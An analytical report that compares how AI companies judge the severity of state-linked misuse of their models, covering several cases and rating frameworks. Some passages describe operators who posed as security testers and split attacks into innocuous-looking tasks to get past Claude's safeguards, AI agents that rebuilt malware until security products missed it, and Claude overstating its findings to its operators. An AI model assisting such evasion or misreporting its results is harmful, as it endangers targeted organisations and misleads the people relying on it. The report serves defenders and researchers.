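# Making AI misuse severity assessments comparable across companies

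## What a judgement of misuse severity contains

Companies that offer large AI models to the public also investigate people who abuse them. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google now do the same. These reports describe misuse that a company found and stopped on its own services. Many of the cases involve state-linked actors, which are groups that the company believes work for a government or in its interest. Some of these groups break into computer networks to spy. Others run influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. A threat report usually also includes a judgement of how serious the activity was, but the companies have no shared scale for these judgements.

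In October 2025 Michael Flossman, who leads threat-intelligence engineering at OpenAI, told reporters that every case the company had disrupted showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (Scripps News, *‘Evolution, not revolution’*). A month later, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude models to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic called this a "significant escalation". The two companies were describing different operations, so both may be right. But a reader cannot tell from their words whether they would have described the same operation in the same way.

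### What the investigators can see

Staff investigators at the company write these reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the usual steps. Investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, partners or public sources, work out what the user was doing, and name who is responsible "where the evidence allows". They then ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards and share what they learned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes most of its cases under four headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact.

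Investigators have the prompts, the model's outputs and account data such as the email address used to register, but seldom evidence from the victim. In one malware case OpenAI states that it cannot verify anything that happened off its platform, and Anthropic states that it can see only the use of Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one company's model. Google can see more than most companies because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for victims.

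The information in the logs can also be wrong. In the campaign that Anthropic stopped, Claude often overstated its findings to its operators and reported stolen credentials that did not work, so a count of successes based on the transcripts alone would have been too high. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Evidence from outside a company can overturn its rating. In 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian influence operation, "Stop News", in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far such an operation has spread. The rating rested largely on the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered it after VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign manipulation online, and independent researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited flaws in the websites to plant their material.

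### The questions inside one verdict

Severity is how serious a case of misuse is on a stated dimension, such as the harm done or the help the model gave. If thieves steal a ministry's archive and use the model only to translate file names, the case is severe in harm but may be trivial in the model's help. An analyst who writes "serious" without naming the dimension has already answered at least six questions, but the reader sees only the combined judgement.

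A judgement of severity includes who was responsible. The same phishing email looks worse coming from a spy agency than from a petty criminal, but attribution is often the weakest part of the evidence. For example, OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose working hours, themes and language all fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but declined to attribute the activity on its own authority.

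A severity judgement also includes the model's contribution, or uplift, which is how much more an actor achieved with the AI model than it would have achieved without it. A team that took a month to write convincing letters in Japanese, and now takes a day, has gained uplift in speed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm done with AI, and covers uplift in speed, scale and depth. Capability gained and harm done can differ, because an actor may gain a great deal of capability but lose its accounts before it hurts anyone.

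Autonomy is the share of an operation that the model carried out without a person directing each step. It differs from uplift, though headlines often confuse the two. If a person picks a target and the model works through the next forty steps alone, autonomy is high, but uplift may be low if the group's own staff would have done those steps just as well. The autonomy figure also depends on whether the analyst counts hours of work or decisions to proceed. Anthropic estimated that Claude executed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But people largely controlled the decisions to proceed, approving the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take.

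Measuring uplift requires a baseline, which is the situation without the model. For the Japanese letters, the baseline might be the same team with a dictionary and a free translation website. Analysts have considerable freedom in choosing the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes how companies judge the added risk of a new model against a world with no AI, or against the models of 2023. Several also compare it with what their competitors already offer. The brief concerns risk assessments of models, but analysts face the same choice in every case of misuse.

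The two verdicts from late 2025 use different baselines. OpenAI compared its cases with public knowledge and found no evidence that its models had enabled anything beyond well-documented techniques. Anthropic called the espionage campaign an "escalation" from a case it had reported that summer, in which people still directed the work closely. The campaign might not have looked new by OpenAI's test either, since Anthropic reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

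The harm that followed is also a separate matter, and two influence operations show how little it may correspond to the model's role. In 2025 the operators of "Stop News" wrote video scripts with ChatGPT, cut them into snippets and turned each snippet into a prompt for another company's video generator, but their main account on X had only 172 followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. OpenAI put this operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That rating does not measure how much AI added, because the group had mainly used the models to write internal reports to a superior. Much of what the centre published was original research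 by local employees who did not know that they worked for Russians, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The last two questions apply to every answer above. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true, such as an 80 percent chance that the operators work for a particular government. OpenAI says one scam centre is "highly likely" to be in Myanmar and another scam is "very likely" to come from Nigeria. Nobody can tell which claim is stronger unless each phrase has a stated probability range.

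Analytic confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. An assessment needs to state it separately from the probability. Two analysts may both put the chance of state involvement at 80 percent, one from payment records and the other from the language of the prompts. The second analyst has weaker evidence, so a single new fact could change that estimate substantially.

### One case, two headlines

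Suppose a state-linked group uses AI to try to read the email of foreign government offices. It has done this before without AI, and investigators know the details of both campaigns.

| | Earlier campaign, no model | New campaign, with model |
|---|---|---|
| Offices targeted | 10 | 40 |
| Duration | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Offices entered | 3 | 3 |
| Methods new to defenders | none | none |
| Steps the model carried out alone | none | about 85% |

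Two analysts accept every figure in this invented case but reach different conclusions. The first looks at the harm and concludes that AI made the hackers somewhat more efficient but gave them no new capability. The group entered three offices before and three now, using methods that any defender could look up, and its success rate fell from 30 percent to 7.5 percent. The second sees a major escalation because the group went from fewer than one target a week to more than thirteen, a sixteenfold rise, with AI doing most of the work.

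The two analysts disagree about which row of the table severity refers to. Neither has made an error, and more evidence about the case would not resolve the disagreement. The second analyst is also making a forecast, because a sixteenfold pace matters mainly for what the group might do with it next. A third analyst could use a different baseline, such as a free model that the group could have run on its own computers, and conclude that this company's model added almost nothing.

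### Reliable is not the same as valid

Two checks can show whether such judgements deserve trust. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the claims that an analyst puts at 80 percent, about eight in ten should turn out true. Inter-rater reliability measures how consistently different people rate the same case. If five of ten analysts rate the invented case low and the other five rate it high, reliability is poor. Both measures have standard formulas, which later sections cover.

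Calibration works only for questions that eventually get an answer, as when VIGINUM's research settled the question of the British websites. No later event can show that a case really was a seven out of ten, so the most practical check on a severity grade is agreement between raters, though that check has a limit.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when somebody else applies it, or when the same person applies it again. It is valid if it tracks what its users want to know. A count of an attacker's techniques may well be reliable and still be a poor measure of danger. Security teams classify techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, and two trained people who review the same case should reach similar totals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared such counts with a risk score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic had developed, using 832 accounts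 that the company had banned. The correlation was weak, at 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The group behind the espionage campaign scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. However, the comparison treats Anthropic's own score as the standard of danger, and that score needs validating too.

In the same study, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year it covers. Guru and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change in what attackers do, but they grant that better detection may have contributed. Even with perfectly consistent scoring, the share could have risen if the attackers had stayed the same and the company had become better at catching the worst of them.

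A grade that depends on who gave it cannot be valid for a single case, so reliability has to come first. But reliability does not guarantee validity, because every company could use the same scale, agree on every case, and still be grading the wrong thing.

### Who relies on these judgements

Defenders read threat reports to decide what to prepare for. On 14 November 2025, *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* (Adamski, Joyce and Ames, 2025) passed Anthropic's verdict on to clients of the consultancy PwC as a "groundbreaking shift". Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* urges security chiefs to brief their boards from these reports, but complains that too many organisations treat them as background noise. Without a common scale, a security chief has little basis for choosing between those two reactions.

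Other AI companies also use the reports and have the least trouble with them, because they need the details more than the verdict. OpenAI, for example, found that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed came from an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Policy readers rely more on the summary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, lists OpenAI's October 2025 report among its sources. Groups that grade the companies look at whether such reports exist. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes Anthropic's regular misuse reports in its entry on that company. Publishing therefore counts in a company's favour, but a company that describes its cases strongly may look less safe than one that describes similar cases mildly.

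Researchers combine different companies' judgements of misuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks. That may be true, but a combined judgement is affected by every difference in the reports' baselines and in how they select cases. Anthropic, for example, says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable it has found and are not typical misuse.

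The public mostly sees the headline, and here the invented case has a real counterpart. Anthropic wrote in that September report that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and lone individuals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarised the same report under the subheading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

Descriptive phrases are least useful for tracking trends. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" of AI abuse in November 2025, the same month that Anthropic reported an escalation. A year later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that agentic activity, in which models act with little supervision, had crossed "a significant threshold". A regulator cannot work out from these phrases how much worse misuse became over that year.

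## How companies have described similar state activity

The words companies use to describe state misuse have changed since early 2024, partly because attackers' behavior has changed. Two companies' wording is therefore hard to compare unless both were describing the same actor or scheme. Three pairs of reports come close to that, covering an influence business with paying clients, North Korean employment fraud and a Russian espionage campaign.

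### OpenAI's steady verdict on hacking

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI each published an account of state-linked hackers who had used OpenAI's models. Both companies judged that the models had given these hackers limited help and no notably new methods. Three months later OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. None of the five operations it covers appeared to have gained "meaningfully increased audience engagement or reach" from the company's services, and OpenAI rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale.

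In June 2025 OpenAI described accounts that used infrastructure related to two Chinese hacking groups. The users researched American military networks, repaired scripts and looked for ways to let a language model run parts of a security test. OpenAI had an unusually broad view of this work but found no evidence that its models had given the groups "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what public resources offered. It repeated that finding almost word for word in October 2025 about a Russian-speaking malware developer. In the same report, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language hackers, interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, who used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and debug their tools. It concluded that they had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows".

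In these cases, OpenAI compared the help its models gave with what was already public knowledge. By that test, a model that does a week's work in an hour adds nothing if manuals already describe how to do the work. The assessment can therefore stay the same for years while attackers become much faster.

OpenAI's ratings of influence operations have varied more, because they measure how far an operation spread. In June 2025 OpenAI placed "Sneer Review", an operation of likely Chinese origin, at the low end of Category 3, assuming its likes and views on X and TikTok were authentic. OpenAI had reason to doubt that they were, because the network had generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199. By October 2026 the sham research centre in Latin America had reached Category 5.

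### Anthropic's moving point of comparison

Anthropic tends to compare a new case with those it has already published. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opens with a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort the owners. The thefts potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic described an "unprecedented integration" of AI into the attack and a "fundamental shift" in how criminals can scale their operations.

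In November Anthropic used both expressions again, for the Chinese espionage campaign. It also changed its description of the August extortion scheme. In August it had stressed that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but in November it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true, since a person can direct an operation in which a model makes many choices. But the "significant escalation" that Anthropic announced in November depends on how independent the model had been in the earlier case, and someone who had read only the August report would have thought it more independent.

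The escalation was also more in autonomy than in confirmed harm. The extortionist may have attacked 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The spies targeted roughly 30 organisations and breached a handful.

The August report includes a Chinese operation that resembles the ones OpenAI described in June. Over nine months, a hacker or group used Claude as an adviser and programmer against Vietnamese infrastructure. Anthropic found that Claude had assisted in 12 of the 14 categories of attacker behaviour in MITRE ATT&CK, and that the actor appeared to have broken into telecommunications providers and government databases. The Chinese groups OpenAI described also used its model as an assistant, but OpenAI reported no resulting break-ins. Anthropic's summary covered how widely the actor used Claude and who the victims were, while OpenAI's covered what its model had provided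 beyond public knowledge. The Vietnamese case might well have failed OpenAI's novelty test too.

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the method it had documented in November 2025 had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", and that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in the report. That proportion is weak evidence about misuse in general, because Anthropic did not choose typical cases.

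### GTG-1002

Anthropic calls the group behind the espionage campaign GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for actors that abuse AI. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as it went. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

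The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, so that each request looked acceptable by itself. After a person entered a target, Claude surveyed it, often alongside several other targets. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, several per second. In one intrusion, Claude searched a technology company's databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its continuing access to other teams. If it did, some of the harm happened where Anthropic could not see it.

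The group broke into few of its targets. If "a handful" means three to six, between 10 and 20 percent of the attempts succeeded. But the targets it breached included major technology corporations and government agencies, which Anthropic counts as high-value targets for spies.

Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It sometimes made up data, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

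When the report came out, outside security researchers questioned its claim that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. They also complained that the report contained no technical indicators, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to look for the same intruder in their own networks.

The doubts about the figure are well founded. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula or unit. Its two worked examples do include times. In the longer one, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share of either sequence would be between 86 and 99 percent, but measured by number of decisions, it could be far lower. Anthropic also does not say whether the estimate includes the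 group's work to build its framework.

A rate of several operations a second rules out a person typing questions into a chat window, but it doesn't show how much of the judgement came from the model, because ordinary scanning software also works at that speed without making any decisions. Anthropic had the transcripts, which are better evidence, and its description of long stretches of work between approvals supports a high degree of autonomy, though the precise range of 80 to 90 percent has less support.

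Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, so other companies had little to search for and outsiders could not use it to confirm the break-ins. Anthropic also did not give its grounds for attributing the campaign to China. It did share information with the affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. It may have had few distinctive traces to publish, because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools.

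In its September 2026 report, Anthropic named malware families and included indicators of compromise for a Russian group, which it did not do for GTG-1002. It also described the November 2025 campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", although it had originally called the group state-sponsored without qualification. Anthropic gave no reason for the softer wording, which may be only a matter of style.

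### Google's changing vocabulary

Google's recurring report, the AI Threat Tracker, initially made stronger claims than OpenAI's. In November 2025, Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs, calling this "still nascent" but also "a significant step" towards autonomous malware. In a summary of the findings, Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains".

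Google's language became milder before it became stronger. In February 2026 Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools. *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, from the news site iAfrica, summarized the same report in terms of productivity. In May Google Threat Intelligence Group described a transition from "nascent" AI-enabled operations to "industrial-scale application". But "nascent" in November 2025 referred to a kind of malware, while "industrial-scale" in May referred to the use of models throughout attackers' work, so the change in adjectives alone doesn't show that the threat grew enormously in half a year.

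In September 2026 Google saw "a critical evolution in threat actor methodology" in one operation, according to SecurityBrief. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all within six hours.

The November 2026 edition was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google promoted it with an even broader claim, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The main case was a system that investigators found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system studied software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed the updates. Google believed this was the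 first attack in which AI carried out every stage with no person involved.

A year earlier, Anthropic had said it believed GTG-1002 was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". This and the later claim about exploit_agent can both be true because Anthropic included the word "largely". People had to approve GTG-1002's main steps, but not exploit_agent's.

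Google's wording was stronger in November 2026, but the evidence of harm and state involvement was thinner. Google named neither a group nor a government. Otto reports that it identified the operators as Russian speakers from comments in the code. The server held data stolen from victims and suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some of the AI-made attack code did not work.

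In the same coverage, Matthews quotes a more restrained assessment from John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Hultquist said that attackers for the most part "aren't using new groundbreaking methods to break into systems". He said they were still exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but with much greater speed and scale. Under OpenAI's novelty test, his description would support a verdict of "incremental". Google used the same evidence to announce a threshold because it was judging autonomy and speed. The contrast that seemed to divide OpenAI from Anthropic in late 2025 therefore also appears within Google's account of one set of cases.

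Otto reports that Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count includes every such flaw, however the attackers found it. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of a software update in October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them, so a count of AI-made attack programs would greatly overstate the danger.

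### The influence business called "A2Z"

The first matched pair concerns one actor at two different times. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off a network of accounts that wrote political comments, many praising Azerbaijan, for X and Facebook. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) suggests the network may have been a commercial business. Some of its accounts began posting again in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated, though they had not come from OpenAI's models. In April 2025 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an "influence-as-a-service" operation on the same two platforms. OpenAI later linked that operation to the actor behind A2Z.

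The two companies' counts of accounts in the network are close. OpenAI found about 150 and suspected more, while Anthropic counted over 100. Neither company found that the operation attracted a large audience. The most popular X account in OpenAI's sample had 222 followers, and typical posts there drew single-digit engagement. Anthropic reported that nothing went viral, but added that the operators were aiming for sustained contact with people.

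The companies' assessments sound much further apart. OpenAI put the operation at the "top end of Category Two", with a risk that it could break into Category Three. Anthropic called it "the most novel case of misuse" in the report. Anthropic was struck that Claude decided whether each false persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. OpenAI's models had analysed posts and drafted replies, but OpenAI did not describe them as choosing among these actions. The operators may well have given AI a larger role by the time they used Claude.

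Anthropic also wrote that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This figure describes contact between the false accounts and real ones, and the false accounts could have started nearly all of it. OpenAI reported how many people responded, so Anthropic's figure doesn't show that the operation had a larger audience than OpenAI found. Anthropic published no follower counts, so its report doesn't show whether the audience had grown.

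The two companies were closer on uplift than their verdicts suggest. OpenAI judged that an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team before AI. That is a considerable saving in labour, but a rating based on audience does not count it. OpenAI added that dependence on AI had made the network easier to disrupt, since losing the model interrupted many parts of the work at once.

### North Korean remote workers

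For several years North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the government. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each found users who appeared to belong to such schemes. Neither company showed that these were the same people, so this pair of cases is matched by type of fraud, not by group.

OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the fraudsters tried to use AI at each step of getting a job. A core group automated the writing of résumés and looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops. Others, who may have been contractors, used ChatGPT to fill in applications and answer interview questions. OpenAI could not determine the location or nationality of any of them, and said only that their behaviour was consistent with known North Korean schemes. It thought they had probably built AI into their process "to increase their efficiency",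 but said it could not independently assess whether they had succeeded.

Two months later, Anthropic reported that AI was "fundamentally transforming" the scale and effectiveness of these schemes. About 80 percent of the Claude use it saw, such as building websites, writing code and answering colleagues' messages, was consistent with people who already held a job. Another 10 percent was interview preparation. Anthropic argued that the government previously had to train its workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. With Claude, people who could not write basic code were keeping engineering jobs.

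Anthropic had evidence of daily work for an employer, which OpenAI lacked. Such work shows that an application succeeded, so it justifies a stronger judgement about whether the fraud works at all. To support the bigger claim that AI transformed the whole scheme, Anthropic would need to know how many workers North Korea placed, or how much they earned, before and after they had AI. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that sum covers all the workers and does not separate out what AI added.

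The evidence for dependence also has a weakness, because Anthropic inferred the users' lack of skill from what they asked, such as how to use Outlook or what a smiling emoticon meant. These questions suggest serious gaps, but people also ask a model to do things they could do themselves, and skilled workers who seldom needed Claude would hardly appear in its logs. Anthropic's wording also becomes firmer within the report, from "apparent dependency on AI" in the summary of the case to "complete dependency" in the key findings that follow.

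### The Russian hotel campaign

Only the last pair covers overlapping hacking operations from different positions. Microsoft saw attacks on networks, and Anthropic saw the attackers' use of Claude.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign it called CaptiveCrunch. Since early May, the attackers had been manipulating traffic on guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar businesses worldwide. Some of the activity led victims to imitations of Microsoft's services. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft called the attacks "widespread but targeted".

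Anthropic published its account in September under the name GTG-20006 and identified CaptiveCrunch as the method used in the hotel operation. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The attackers matched guest records with data from the guests' devices to pick out people of interest, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, wording more cautious than Microsoft's direct statement.

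The hotel operation was only part of what Anthropic described. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, copied email from at least eight of them, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It used AI throughout its work, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who used to force attackers into slow, expensive changes whenever they learned to detect a tool.

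Microsoft also reported that the group used AI. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers*, the company dated the campaign to at least May but saw "AI-assisted operations" as early as February. It is less clear whether the two companies give AI equal weight, because an early date does not measure how much AI contributed, and "widespread but targeted" describes only the reach of the attacks.

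Anthropic's conclusion about costs is also more tentative than the phrase suggests. It writes that capable attackers can now evade detection faster than defenders can respond "at least in theory". It describes how the group designed its agents to work but gives no figures for how long a rebuilt program stayed undetected. The case also offers little support for another of the report's themes, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. If the attribution is right, this group belonged to one of Russia's most prolific espionage organisations and had considerable skill before it used AI.

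### How much disagreement is left

The table sets the matched pairs beside the cases that have no counterpart from another company.

| Case | Company and date | Facts reported | Severity phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z influence business | OpenAI, October 2024 | About 150 accounts; little engagement | "top end of Category Two" |
| Same actor, later activity | Anthropic, April 2025 | Over 100 accounts; nothing viral; Claude chose how accounts reacted to posts | "most novel case of misuse" |
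| North Korean remote workers | OpenAI, June 2025 | AI used at each step of job applications; success unknown | "to increase their efficiency" |
| Same type of fraud | Anthropic, August 2025 | About 80% of use consistent with holding a job | "fundamentally transforming" |
| Russian hotel campaign | Microsoft, July 2026 | Attacks through guest Wi-Fi networks worldwide | "widespread but targeted" |
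| Same group, wider activity | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 20 organisations targeted; malware rebuilt by AI agents | "inverted the cost back onto defenders" |
| Chinese-language phishing group (unmatched) | OpenAI, October 2025 | Phishing emails and debugging of tools | "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" |
| GTG-1002 (unmatched) | Anthropic, November 2025 | About 30 targets; a handful of break-ins; 80–90% of tactical work by the model | "significant escalation" |
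| exploit_agent (unmatched) | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026 | No person in the loop; number of victims undisclosed | "Crosses a Significant Threshold" |

The accounts in each of the three pairs do not directly contradict each other on the facts. Most of the apparent disagreement about A2Z arises because OpenAI was rating the audience and Anthropic was describing the method. For the Russian campaign, the companies agree on the probable actor and that AI was used, but how much the AI mattered remains unresolved.

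OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on the North Korean worker fraud differ the most. OpenAI declined to judge whether the fraud had succeeded, while Anthropic concluded that AI had changed the whole scheme. They differ partly because Anthropic could see the workers' daily tasks, but its conclusion still lacks a comparison with the years before AI.

Three pairs are too few to estimate how often the companies would disagree about an identical case. Anthropic wrote one account in every pair, each time later than the other company and in stronger language. The stronger language could reflect Anthropic's style, or attackers may have been making fuller use of AI by the time Anthropic reported on them. GTG-1002 cannot help distinguish these explanations because the table has no other company's account of it.

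## Why the descriptions differ

Six causes could make similar operations sound different in different companies' reports. The companies may ask different questions, use different baselines, see different parts of an operation, or publish different kinds of case. Attackers may behave differently across services and over time. Finally, each company has its own interest in how readers react to what it reports. All six causes can operate at once, but they leave different evidence.

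### Different questions about the same facts

OpenAI mainly asks whether its model gave attackers an ability they could not have got from public sources. Anthropic asks what AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, and Google's latest reports stress autonomy. If the companies disagree because they ask different questions, one company's report should contain evidence for another company's verdict.

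OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on the Chinese-language phishing group, does contain such evidence. OpenAI found no new capability but judged that ChatGPT had probably helped the group make fewer language errors, write routine code faster and adjust more quickly when something failed. Anthropic would count those gains as uplift in speed. The case would still not score high on every measure, because people directed the work and were not especially skilled. For example, they discussed encryption in detail with ChatGPT but then used a simple fixed key.

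The difference between the questions is clearer in the case of GTG-1002. Its techniques were ordinary, but Guru and colleagues attribute its top risk score to how Claude linked them together and chose what to examine next.

The opposite also happens. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported with "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. This case would probably pass OpenAI's test. But Google may have stopped the attack before it began, and the evidence does not show how much the model did alone.

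The ratings in this table come from applying each question to the published facts. The companies did not assign them.

| Operation | New capability | Speed and scale | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language phishing group | None found | Some gain in speed | Low |
| GTG-1002 | Little or none | High | High |
| Criminals' unknown flaw | Probably yes | Large attack planned, perhaps prevented | Unknown |

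A single company can also use different criteria within one report. In May, Google judged attackers largely by scale, describing their "industrial-scale" use of AI. But it judged the influence operators who had used its Gemini models by novelty, writing that none of their attempts had "created breakthrough capabilities".

Even a single question, such as whether AI ran an attack from end to end, can get different answers if "end to end" is not defined. Google believed in November 2026 that exploit_agent was the first attack that AI had run from end to end. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. Both claims can be true if Google counts finding a new flaw as part of the attack, because a ransomware operation can use a flaw that is already known.

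Analysts from all three companies could test this explanation by grading the same anonymised case file, first with one overall grade and then with separate scores for novelty, speed, scale, depth and autonomy. If the choice of question causes the differences, the overall grades will vary much more than the separate scores. Depth may be an exception, because Anthropic uses the word both for how far an attacker can reach and for how much knowledge AI supplies.

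### Different baselines

Two analysts who agree to measure speed can still disagree about the baseline. In the invented email campaign described earlier, the group targeted 40 offices in three weeks, or about 13 a week. Suppose the analysts also know how fast the group would have worked in four other situations.

| Baseline | Offices per week | Uplift in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The group's earlier campaign, without AI | 0.8 | 16 times |
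| No AI, but the best public hacking tools | 4 | 3.3 times |
| The same group a year earlier, with an older model | 5 | 2.7 times |
| A free model on the group's own computers | 10 | 1.3 times |

Every figure in the last column is correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others. The comparison with no AI shows how much AI as a whole has helped the group. The comparison with a free model shows how much the group would lose if this company closed the group's accounts, which is more relevant to judging the company.

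The companies measure misuse against different baselines. OpenAI usually uses publicly available knowledge. Anthropic measures uplift against having no AI, but in its September 2026 report it also compares campaigns with what was possible "even just a year ago". Attackers already had AI a year ago, so this is a different baseline from having no AI. Google often measures change since its own previous report.

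Baselines also change over time. Anthropic notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build around its model. An identical operation would therefore show less uplift over public tools today than in 2025, though it would harm its victims just as much.

The free-model baseline is the hardest to establish. Some criminals work hard to reach the leading commercial models. One group that Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, all of which failed. This effort suggests the group expected more from that model than from the free ones. But stolen access also provides free computing power and hides the thief's activity behind the real customer's name, so theft alone is weak evidence that a model is better than the free ones.

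Some apparent alternatives also depend on the large companies. In February 2026 Google described Xanthorox, an underground service presented as an independent model that ran on commercial models whose safeguards had failed. An analyst who counted it as independent would underestimate what the commercial models contributed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets a baseline without AI before estimating uplift. Companies could do the same for each case, then repeat the calculation with the other baselines. If two companies' assessments became more similar whenever they used the same baseline, the choice of baseline would explain much of the difference between them. Outsiders cannot run this test without figures that the companies seldom publish.

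### Different views of an operation

Google has a wider view than most AI companies. CyberInsider reports that Google's September 2026 tracker drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, the tracking of known hackers, and detections on Google's own platforms. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025.

Investigators inside a victim's network can often find out what the attacker took, but they may have no record of the prompts the attacker gave an AI model. Google did not think the criminals in the May 2026 case had used Gemini. It inferred that they had used AI from their code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. In such a case, Google may know more about the damage than an AI company would, but less about how much of the work the model did.

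Actors also split their work between models. OpenAI saw the phishing group polishing emails. The group also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether it went ahead or which model it used. If it did go ahead, the most automated part of the operation happened elsewhere. The exploit_agent system combined commercial models with others that ran on local machines. Local models leave no logs with any AI company.

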